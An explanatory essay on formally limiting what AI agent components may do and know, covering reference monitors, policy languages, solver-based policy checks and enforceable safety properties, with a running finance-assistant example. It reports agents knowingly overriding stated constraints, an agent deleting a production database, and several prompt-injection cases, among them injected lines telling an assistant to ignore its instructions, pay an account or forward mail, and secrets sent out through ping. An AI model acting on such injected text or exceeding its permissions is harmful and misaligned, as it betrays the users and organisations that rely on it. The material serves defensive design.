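# Formal limits on what an AI component may do and know: specification, enforcement and proof

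## What does it mean to restrict the scope of an AI component?

Most AI systems now in use consist of several parts. A system that handles a company's invoices or writes its software typically contains one or more language models, a memory store and a set of tools, which are ordinary programs that search files, send mail or move money. Some systems also have sub-agents, which are models that take over pieces of a task. Each part with its own inputs and outputs is a component. A component's scope consists of the actions its designers allow it to take, the information they allow it to use and the conditions they built it for.

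Designers can try to keep a component within its scope by telling it its limits, which for a language model means writing them into its instructions. They can also build the rest of the system so that actions outside those limits cannot take effect. Computer security researchers have worked on such barriers since the early 1970s, and most of the concepts now used to restrict AI components come from their field.

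A language model only produces text. To affect anything else, it issues a tool call, a structured request for other software to carry out, such as "pay" with a payee and an amount. Other software can act as a barrier by refusing the request before it takes effect. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. The model makes a request, software executes it, the result goes back into the model's input as text, and the model makes its next request.

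Take a company's finance assistant. A document reader extracts the text of invoices and incoming mail, a planning model decides what to do next, and a payment tool transfers money. The assistant can also look up company records and send mail. The company wants three rules to hold:

- The payment rule: pay only approved suppliers, at most €5,000 per supplier per day.
- The mail rule: no mail to an outsider may depend on both an untrusted document and payroll data.
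- The merger rule: staff without clearance get a model that does not contain the merger files.

An untrusted document, here, is any document that somebody outside the company could have written.

### Authority, knowledge and operating domain

The payment rule limits authority, the set of actions a component may take. Authority is the most familiar kind of scope because ordinary software has it too. For example, a program may be allowed to read a file but not to change it.

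Knowledge is harder to restrict because it reaches a model by two routes. Some arrives during the run, in documents, tool results and messages from other components. The rest is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where file permissions have no effect. If a company trains a model on the merger files, locking the folder afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The merger rule therefore has to control which model each member of staff can use.

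Even for information that arrives during the run, limiting what a component may read does not control what it may pass on. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described a further control, which they called "putting strings on information". Their example is a tax adviser who has to see a client's income but should not be able to pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They knew of few computer systems that attempted this, all of them incomplete. The mail rule is a restriction of this kind. The assistant may read both payroll data and a stranger's invoice, but no mail to an outsider may draw on both. Limits on authority over money do not enforce this rule, because a model that cannot pay anyone can still reveal a salary in a reply.

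The idea of an operating domain comes from the engineering of vehicles and industrial plant. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that self-driving is easier on motorways than on city streets, so engineers may assure a car for motorways only and require it to disengage elsewhere. The car then has to recognise where it is. If it uses machine learning to do this, the limit is only as reliable as the learned component, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask for separate assurance of the detector, which they think may be simple enough to build without AI. General-purpose language models are harder to restrict in this way. The same report observes that their hazards depend on every function someone might ask of them and every environment in which someone might deploy them, so there is no obvious boundary at which they should disengage.

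### Instructions and enforcement

The easiest way to impose the payment rule is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text. This often works, but how often varies a great deal by model and type of rule. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on simulated economic tasks and found violation rates from 2.7% to 54.6%. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under stated constraints, every model broke constraints in more than half of the instances, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83%.

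Some of the failures have little to do with misunderstanding. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, records several cases in which a model correctly identified a constraint and then gave reasons for proceeding anyway. The payment rule is also largely a prohibition, which makes it more likely to fail in long conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 4,416 trials, found that as a conversation goes on, models become less likely to follow instructions not to do something, but keep following instructions to do something.

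Other failures occur because the model lacks necessary facts, and no instruction can prevent them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) added an organisation's general rules to the system prompt but withheld the facts that the models needed to apply them. Violations fell for some models, but inconsistently, and did not disappear. Similarly, a planning model that has never seen the list of approved suppliers cannot reliably keep to it, however well it follows instructions.

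The case for enforcement does not depend on the exact compliance rates in these tests. Most of the models tested have newer successors, which may well comply more often. But Christodorescu and colleagues observe that training a model never to do something gives a guarantee that holds only with some probability, which depends on the inputs. If a model refuses a forbidden request 99 times in 100, an attacker who can choose the inputs will look for one that gets past the refusal. A payment gateway that adds up the day's transfers and rejects any that would take the total above €5,000 behaves the same way whatever the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, therefore does not count a prohibited action as a violation if the system blocks it before execution, so the planning model may request anything.

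Instructions are still useful. According to the same paper, defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, while controls outside it require engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. Outside enforcement also helps more with some rules than with others. One frequent error in *CCTU* was exceeding a limit on the number of tool calls, which a counter of a few lines would have prevented. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, privacy was the most often violated category for five of the eight models, and privacy rules depend on judgements about context that a counter cannot make. Outside enforcement works best when a rule is numerical or names the objects it covers, but the better models already follow such rules fairly well unless someone tries to mislead them.

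### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. An invoice could carry a similar line telling the finance assistant to pay a particular account.

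The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the document as one stream of text. CyberScoop quotes a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a command. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models so far have no equivalent remedy. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists current attempts, such as detecting injections, marking text as data, or training models to give priority to real instructions. The agency objects that all of them try to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it.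 It prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using authority the outsider lacks.

A blanket order to ignore instructions found in documents would also rule out too much useful behaviour. Agents learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, which consists of instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a problem report, finds that the report depends on another one, and decides to summarise both without being told to. Most users would be pleased. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current systems have poor information about where instructions come from.

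Enforcing the payment rule partly avoids the difficulty. The gateway blocks any transfer to an unapproved account, so it does not need to detect whether an injection has occurred. But an injected line could still cause the assistant to pay an approved supplier €4,900 that the company does not owe, and the rule would permit the payment.

### Policy, mechanism and assurance

Whether the rule is good is a separate question from whether it holds. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* divides computer security into three questions: what the system is supposed to do (policy), how it does it (mechanism), and whether it works (assurance).

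For the payment rule, the policy must define what counts as an approved supplier and when a day begins. Formal policy languages are used to state such definitions precisely. The mechanism is the gateway's code together with what Lampson calls the setup, the data that control what the code does, in this case the list of suppliers and the running totals. Assurance is the evidence that the code and setup together do what the policy requires. Any of the three can fail while the other two are sound. Even if the gateway's code has no flaws, it gives no protection if every clerk can edit the supplier list, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the people who wrote it intended. Policy errors also tend to grant too much access rather than too little. Lampson notes that too little access stops people from working and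 draws complaints at once, whereas too much goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack.

Testing gives weak assurance against an adversary. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, discussed the "tiger teams" that the military hired to break into its computers. Every team Anderson knew of had succeeded. A tiger team can show that a system has a flaw, but when it finds none, Anderson wrote, the security of the system is unknown.

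### The reference monitor and the trusted base

Anderson's panel studied computers shared by people with different security clearances. It assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run his own programs, so physical barriers around the computer would not stop him. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model in an agent in much the same way. The model is already inside the system and may follow an attacker's instructions after a prompt injection.

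The panel's answer was the reference monitor: software, with hardware support, that checks every attempt by a program or user to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program or user may do. In an AI system it stands outside the model and checks each requested action against the policy before the action takes effect. Anderson set three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because whoever can alter the monitor can switch off the rules.
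- It must always run. If some programs bypass the check, security depends on those programs as well, and they have to meet the same requirements as the monitor.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it satisfies the other two.

The study applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and it mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always take place. The operating system did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and several teams had already broken in.

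Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery and maintenance. For an AI agent, it means that no external effect can occur without passing the monitor. If the planning model can call the payment tool and also open a web browser, checking only the payment tool leaves the bank's website uncovered. Agents have found such unchecked routes in practice. Checking the browser is also awkward, because the agent's actions there are clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policy in those terms. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the monitor may consist of several checkpoints, provided that together they cover every relevant action and cannot be bypassed.

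Some designers use a second language model as the monitor. It can use context that a fixed rule cannot, but it meets Anderson's requirements poorly. There is no precise specification to verify it against, it may have billions of weights, and inputs that mislead the first model may mislead it too.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. What it includes depends on the policy. In an example of Lampson's, if an office network's only rule is that its machines may reach the web and no other internet service, the trusted base is the firewall. If a second rule forbids running downloaded software, the trusted base also includes the browser and its settings. For the payment rule, it includes the gateway, the supplier list, the running totals and the underlying operating system. The planning model is deliberately left out, so that the rule still holds if the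 company replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it.

### Why language models strain least privilege

A monitor enforces whatever permissions it receives, even broad ones. The standard advice on how many to grant is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They compare it to the military's need-to-know rule. The main benefit of least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, access is refused unless someone justifies permitting it. A mistake then tends to show up as a refused request, which people notice.

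The advice assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. This is reasonable for a phone app, because its developer built it for a fixed set of tasks and can list the permissions they need for the user to see at installation. A language model in an agent can attempt almost any task a person can describe, so nobody knows which permissions it needs until the request arrives. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example from GitLab, a site where programmers track faults in their software. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, but not access anything else in the user's account. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, and those permissions no longer fit the task. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the new request alone, which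 is secure but loses what the agent has learned. If the system keeps the memory, it has to derive the new permissions while exposed to text from strangers.

Developers can avoid this work by granting broad permissions from the start. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let the network command `ping` run freely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an injected instruction could use `ping` to send secrets off the machine. Alternatively, a language model can translate each request into a policy for the monitor to enforce. The monitor then enforces the policy exactly, but the policy may be wrong, and the paper lists reliable translation among the open research problems.

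The finance assistant avoids most of this because its job is narrow enough for the company to write the rules beforehand. However, those rules will also make it refuse a genuine €5,200 invoice from an approved supplier.

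## How is the boundary of a component's authority written down?

A reference monitor can enforce only what its designers have written in a formal language. Policy languages differ mainly in what a rule can refer to. The simplest rules name a component and a tool, while others refer to the arguments of a call or to everything that happened earlier in the run. A richer language lets designers draw the boundary more tightly, but its policies are harder to write and check.

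### Lists of permitted tools

The oldest notation is the access matrix, which Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for each component and a column for each resource, and each cell lists the operations that the component may perform on the resource. For the finance assistant, part of the matrix might look like this:

| | Incoming documents | Supplier list | Payroll records | Payment tool | Mail tool |
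|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | read | | | | |
| Planning model | | read | read | call | call |
| Payment tool | | read | | | |

An empty cell in the access matrix means no access. A system can store the matrix by column, so that each resource has a list of the components that may use it, or by row, so that each component has a list of the resources it may use. Entries stored by row can be capability tokens, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant the right to use it.

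The list of allowed tools in an agent framework is one row of this matrix, and the row can change during a run. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a scheme in which each tool's description states what the agent must know before using it, what the tool produces, its risk level and the authorisations it needs. Reading counts as low risk, a reversible change as medium, and sending, deleting or paying as high. A tool above low risk appears in the model's menu only if it lies on a minimal path to the user's goal and its authorisations are already present. The mail tool, for example, stays out of the menu until someone has confirmed the recipient. The monitor then never has to refuse a call to a hidden tool, as long as the surrounding software rejects requests for tools that are not on the menu. The authorisations must also come from a trusted source.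 When Iyer and Babu let injected text set the "recipient confirmed" entry, the defence collapsed.

The list does not restrict how the model uses the tools on it, however often the list changes. The paper on *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to refund the person who sent money last week. The shortest workable list has two tools, one for reading past transactions and one for sending money. This list keeps the assistant away from the user's mail but still lets it send any amount to any account.

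### Rules about a single call

To limit the amount and the payee, a rule has to refer to the arguments of the call. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services released as open source, is a common choice. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource and the context, which holds any further facts. Rules either permit or forbid. Cedar refuses a request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit". The payment rule looks roughly like this, with the supplier as the resource:

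```
permit (
  principal == Component::"planning_model",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
)
when { context.paid_today + context.amount <= 5000 };
```

Other general-purpose policy languages would also work. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares Cedar with Rego and the older standard XACML. Rego accepts structured input of any kind. XACML can permit or deny a request, and can also answer that a policy does not apply or that the facts are insufficient for a decision.

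*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of rule to AI agents. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value or a text pattern. One rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is "alice". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

Cedar is stateless (it keeps no record of earlier requests), so it cannot calculate the `paid_today` value that the rule above depends on. The gateway has to add up the day's transfers and supply the total. If that total is too low, Cedar can permit too much even though it applies the rule correctly.

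### Rules about the history of a run

Suppose the company adds a condition that the assistant may pay an invoice only after a manager has approved it. In one run, a manager approves invoice 17 and the planning model then requests payment. In another, the model makes an identical request without any approval. Cedar decides using only the request and the stored data that come with it, so if neither records the approval, Cedar must give both requests the same answer. The condition requires different answers, so no Cedar policy using only that information can express it.

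The company could add a field called `invoice_approved` to the context. The Cedar rule would then be easy to write, but the code that sets the field would have to search the run for the approval.

A temporal language lets the rule itself refer to earlier events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, record a run as a trace, in which each event has an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a limited record of the output. Their language has six standard forms. One of them, precedence, allows an event only if some other event came before it. With the notation slightly simplified, the new condition is:

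```
prec( action = pay             and invoice = x,
      action = approve_invoice and invoice = x and status = success )
```

The variable `x` ties the two events to the same invoice. The rule holds if every payment in the trace comes after an approval of the same invoice. Other forms prohibit an event or require one event to follow another. If a rule requires a later event, VIGIL can check it only at the end of the run.

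This rule leaves gaps. If the planning model can call `approve_invoice` itself, it can satisfy the condition without a manager, so the access matrix has to reserve that action for people. After one approval, the rule also permits any number of payments of the same invoice. If a manager approves invoice 17 for €400, the rule still permits a payment of €4,000. A second precedence rule for the amount would not help, because the approval of a different invoice for €4,000 would satisfy it. Wu and colleagues close these gaps by attaching an approval to one complete payment, with its payee, amount and other details fixed, and making the resulting permission usable only once.

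In Sapien's language, a policy is a pattern for the whole sequence of calls, built from regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. The pattern `approve . pay` permits one payment after one approval, but not a second payment. Patterns can also store the result of a call and use it later. For the refund, the policy can require the assistant to read the transactions first, and then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appeared in last week's list. Independent subtasks can interleave in any order, as long as each keeps its own sequence.

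Some conditions depend on facts that don't appear in the run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rule language can query the state of the tools as well as the trace. One rule allows a shop's customer-service agent to open an order only if the agent has already successfully looked up the customer by email, the order exists, and the shop's database shows that the order belongs to that customer.

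How much the history matters depends on whether a violation extends over several steps or shows in a single call. Li and colleagues assembled 152 recorded runs in which agents used packaged tools with written rules, and many of the violations extended over several steps. Of the 72 runs with violations, VIGIL found 69, Progent found 40, and AgentSpec, a rule language that evaluates each rule when the agent proposes the action that triggers it, found 34. The three systems' results were much closer on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection where a single call usually reveals the violation. The gap on the 152 runs is in the expected direction, but Li and colleagues chose those runs themselves, so its size is weak evidence about ordinary use.

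### Interfaces that cannot express a forbidden action

Designers can also leave a forbidden action out of the language in which the model makes requests. The company could replace the finance assistant's payment tool with one that lets the model choose only from a list of approved unpaid invoices and takes the payee and amount from the company's own records. The model then cannot name an account or a sum. If an injected line told it to pay €4,900 that the company does not owe, it could not request the payment unless somebody had already approved such an invoice. Some software still has to keep track of the history, by updating the list whenever a manager approves an invoice or the tool pays one.

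Agent-C gets a similar effect by constraining the model's output. With open-weight models, it checks a tool call while the model is still generating it and forces a different continuation if the call would break a rule. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C rejects any call that breaks a rule and asks for another.

Typed tools, whose arguments must have a stated form, appear to reduce violations even without explicit guardrails, though many remain. Hong and colleagues used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records, to compare agents that sent raw web requests with agents that used typed tools for the same functions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that unsafe runs fell from 39% to 23% with typed tools on ordinary tasks, and from 78% to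 62% on tasks designed to provoke violations.

Types also improve the rules. In the Cedar policies that Mondl and colleagues published, an early rule against overly broad queries received all the arguments as one piece of text, so it could only list particular forbidden numbers. After they gave the record count its own numeric field, the rule could forbid any count above 50, including values such as 75 and 1,000 that the list had missed. Types help little with a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, because its only argument is a string that can express almost any action.

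### Checking a policy before deployment

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes a logical formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The theories cover things like arithmetic and text. To analyse a policy, an engineer translates it into a formula whose unknowns are the fields of a request, then uses the solver to check all possible requests at once.

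To check whether the payment rule ever permits a single payment above €5,000, the engineer uses the solver to search for a request that satisfies the rule and has an amount greater than 5,000. The solver unexpectedly finds one, with `paid_today` = −3,000 and `amount` = 8,000, which add up to exactly 5,000. The rule allows a negative running total, and a gateway that books refunds as negative payments could produce one. The company can add the condition that `paid_today` is at least zero and run the search again. The solver then reports that no such request exists, a result that covers every possible request and not just the ones a tester thought of.

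Engineers can put other questions about a policy in the same form:

- Contradiction: does the policy permit any request at all for this action? If not, the rules exclude each other and the tool is unusable.
- Redundancy: does removing a rule change the decision on any request? If not, the other rules already do its work.
- Change: does a new version permit any request that the old version refuses? If not, the update only narrows the agent's authority.

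A rule can be redundant without being a mistake. The medical policies of Mondl and colleagues contain one rule requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity before changing a record, and another requiring the user to confirm the change. Both rules test the same field, and the second blocks everything that the first blocks, so a solver would mark the first as redundant. That result would show that two separate requirements depend on a single true-or-false value, which other software computes by searching the conversation.

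Li and colleagues point to Zelkova as evidence that a solver can analyse access policies of the kind that cloud services use. Such analysis requires a restricted language. Sapien's conditions can be arbitrary Python functions, which the engine runs on actual values when the call arrives, and in general no solver can determine what such a function would do on every input. VIGIL uses a solver, but only to check the events of one run, so the result doesn't extend to other runs. A solver also can't detect that the limit should have been €500, because that fact is not in the formula.

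### Where the policy comes from

Engineers can write a narrow policy by hand. The finance assistant's payment rule, for example, takes a few lines. The work grows quickly as the source text gets longer. For MedAgentBench, Hong and colleagues wrote enforcement code for 23 of the 88 rules in an ordinary-language policy.

A model can instead infer the policy from the user's task. Progent does this and revises the policy as the run proceeds. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week" says:

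1. The first policy permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model that maintains the policy proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. The solver finds that the new policy permits calls that the old one refused, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. The solver finds no newly permitted call, and the change takes effect automatically.
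4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If it deceives the model into proposing the mail-sending tool, the solver again reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that these updates may loosen the restrictions when a tool result contains hostile text. The criticism seems to concern a version that relied on two model prompts to filter the updates. The solver now prevents the restrictions from being loosened silently, but it cannot distinguish a legitimate expansion from an injected one, since both follow from something in an email. The approver has to make that judgement, and Progent also has a setting that approves every expansion.

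In Sapien, a model writes the policy before the agent has read anything. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an injected document cannot reach it at that stage. If the user asks the agent to complete the items on a to-do list, the model leaves a gap in the policy, which Sapien fills after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can write to the list can presumably influence that part of the policy, but not the rest.

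The third source is standing text, such as an agent's instructions or an organisation's written rules. In June 2026, Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera built a pipeline that translates such text into Cedar. Ordinary code first derives a schema from the tool descriptions. The schema fixes the actions and fields that a rule may mention. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then drafts the rules. Cedar's tools check the draft for syntax errors, fields that are not in the schema, conflicts and rules that can never apply. They return any errors to the model, up to three times. A second model judges whether the rules match the text. For the test on MedAgentBench, another model also transcribed constraints from Hong and colleagues' code, because the written policy did not contain them.

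The evaluation applied the finished rules to recorded runs. The rules blocked 30% to 58% of runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's tools, and 72% to 86% on adversarial tasks. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to broader coverage, since the pipeline turned more of the 88 requirements into rules than Hong and colleagues had. The Cedar rules still blocked 56% of the ordinary-task runs in which Hong and colleagues' guardrails had already removed every violation of their 23 rules.

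The result is harder to interpret because the Cedar rules also blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record on ordinary, benign benchmark tasks. One likely reason is that the policy requires the user to confirm every change explicitly, and the recorded runs may contain few confirmations. A policy that refused every change would have blocked 100% of these runs, and the evaluation did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that are too narrow.

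Other measurements of translation are discouraging too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a recall of 70.96% for rules that a model generated for AgentSpec, so the model missed almost three in ten necessary constraints. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That task is harder than writing one access rule, because a planning language has to describe a whole domain and all its actions. The review also gives most of the field's main findings its lowest grade of certainty. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic, and report that frontier models can translate ordinary language into Agent-C's notation.

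### Coverage and faithfulness

A translated policy has coverage if every requirement in the source text has a rule. If a rule is missing, a prohibited action remains possible. The policy is faithful if every rule is based on a requirement, since a rule without one blocks work that nobody meant to forbid. Mondl and colleagues make both properties easier to check by labeling each Cedar rule with the passage or line of code it came from.

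The published rules omit four of the eight sections of the medical policy, including those on how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning. Checking such requirements means judging the meaning of the agent's text, which Cedar cannot do.

The labels are less useful for finding rules that decide the wrong cases. One requirement is that the agent retrieve only what it needs, and the corresponding rule forbids queries for more than 50 records, a number that isn't in the requirement. According to the pipeline's comments, legitimate queries in the recorded runs were usually for ten records or fewer. Another requirement is that the agent confirm whether a duplicate entry is intentional, but the rule forbids duplicates outright. In both cases the requirement and the rule are matched to each other, so neither shows up as a failure of coverage or faithfulness.

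Rules that people have examined closely can have the same problem. In Kamath and colleagues' shop example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the formula does not check whether the card exists or whose it is. In *VIGIL*, a rule about bulk changes to a calendar lost the word "bulk" in translation, so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

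A stricter standard, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls mutual entailment, requires the text and the policy to agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. The paper concludes that nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous and any procedure that interprets it will sometimes be wrong. For example, the finance assistant's limit of €5,000 per supplier per day could refer to calendar days or to any period of 24 hours. With calendar days, the assistant may pay a supplier €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after. Both readings produce a policy with full coverage and no extra rules. The paper suggests that researchers first fix the vocabulary, for instance by defining which data count as sensitive, and then look for restricted kinds of text that a machine can compare with a policy more reliably. It also suggests requiring every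 translator to have a limit on how far the policy can diverge from the text.

Even perfect agreement with the text would not show agreement with what the company wanted, because the company may never have considered that one person can own five approved suppliers and receive €25,000 a day.

### Fixed policies and policies for one task

Tiffany and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant needs a new policy for every task. A fixed policy that permits sending money for a refund also permits it when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox.

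Fixed policies have the advantage that people can examine them. An engineer can review the payment rule once, analyse it with a solver and rely on it for thousands of payments. When a model writes a new policy for each request, nobody reads it, and Tiffany and colleagues consider it an advantage of Sapien that nobody has to. But the policy is then only as good as the model's interpretation of the request, and they acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy. In their analysis, which assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, Sapien's policies still allowed 5–7% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 15–38% on a benchmark of longer tasks.

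The two kinds of policy can work together. Progent supports general rules for all tasks as well as rules for the current one. Wu and colleagues allow an action only if both a root policy and an operational policy permit it, and the operational policy can add conditions but not remove any. For the finance assistant, the €5,000 limit would be the root policy, and a request to pay invoice 17 would generate a temporary operational policy that permits only that payment. A mistake in the temporary policy could block the payment or permit the wrong invoice, but it could not raise the limit. This arrangement protects strongly when the fixed rules are tight. A general assistant's fixed rules have to allow almost anything a user might want, so most of its protection comes from the temporary policy, which nobody has reviewed.

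### Permissions that users set

In many products the user sets the limits. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network addresses, 15 asked users for approval during the run, and 14 let users write rules. None asked users to label data as trusted or untrusted, and none relied on a model to check each action against the user's original request.

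Wang and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that human decisions are more reliable than a model's inference about what the user wants. Adoption is weak evidence for that, because companies also choose what is easy to build and explain. The pattern may also be changing, since *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining a model's assessment of actions with permission rules. The argument from missing information is stronger. A request to "fix this bug" does not show whether the user minds the agent editing the production settings, and a better model cannot recover a preference the user never expressed.

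Approval during the run demands the most from users. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to reorganise a program's login code can make Claude Code ask for permission dozens of times, once for each file change or command. They compare this to web browser security warnings, citing studies in which users clicked through more than 90% of some warnings without reading them. Products offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions, but each use widens the agent's authority, and none of the systems Wang and colleagues examined has a principled way to narrow it again.

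Settings chosen at the start require less attention but more foresight. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. Defaults vary widely. The programming assistant Aider has no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access, which is safer but hinders some work.

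Few users can write Cedar or temporal logic, so products also accept rules written in ordinary language in files such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. The agent's model interprets these files, so the rules are instructions, not enforced limits.

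## Which boundaries can a run-time check enforce?

Some rules are easy to write in a formal language but impossible for a monitor to enforce. For example, "Every payment is eventually confirmed" can be written in one line of temporal logic. But when the planning model requests a payment, the monitor has to allow or refuse it immediately, and whether the rule holds depends on a confirmation that has not happened yet. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules have this problem, first for ordinary programs and more recently for AI agents.

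### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch the steps of a single run and halt it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far but, unlike a compiler or a theorem prover, which analyses a program's code, it has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

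Schneider derived three conditions that a policy has to meet before a monitor of this kind can enforce it:

- The policy must judge each run by itself, because the monitor has only one run to go on.
- Nothing that happens later may repair a violation. A run can stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
- Every run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to intervene at some definite step.

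A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. In symbols, let P be the set of acceptable traces. P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P,

```
there is an n such that, for every continuation τ,  σ[1..n] τ  is outside P
```

where σ[1..n] stands for the first n steps of σ. This opening stretch is a bad prefix: once a run has produced it, no continuation can make the run acceptable again.

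The payment rule is a safety property. Its bad prefixes end with a transfer to an unapproved supplier or one that takes the day's total above €5,000. "Every supplier's question eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because any unfinished run could still go on to include the answer. The mail rule, a form of noninterference, fails the condition that a policy must judge each run by itself. A mail depends on payroll data if different data would have changed what the mail contained, so checking the rule means comparing several possible runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) classes the guardrails of AI agents in general as monitors of single runs, which cannot enforce rules that relate one run to another. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "no mail to outsiders once the assistant has read any payroll data".

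### Security automata

Schneider also described the security automaton, which can enforce such policies. It has a set of states, one or more of which are starting states, and transitions that specify how each step of the program changes the state. If a step has no transition from the current state, the monitor halts the program.

Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read":

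| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | go to "file read" | stay | stay |
| File read | stay | halt | stay |

The automaton works only if it meets Anderson's requirements of complete mediation and tamper-proofing, so its designers have to define "sends a message" to cover every way of sending one.

Several automata can run side by side, and a run must then satisfy all their policies. A monitor with a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one. This makes it easy to enforce a policy badly, since a monitor that halts every program before its first step prevents every violation. Later work therefore requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged.

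### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes monitors that can also insert actions into a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the theory to programs that may never finish. Its edit automaton can insert and suppress actions. It can report an action to the program as successful while holding it in a buffer, then carry it out once the run has become acceptable, much as databases handle transactions.

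An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding each payment in a buffer until a confirmation arrives, then releasing both. If no confirmation arrives, no money leaves the account.

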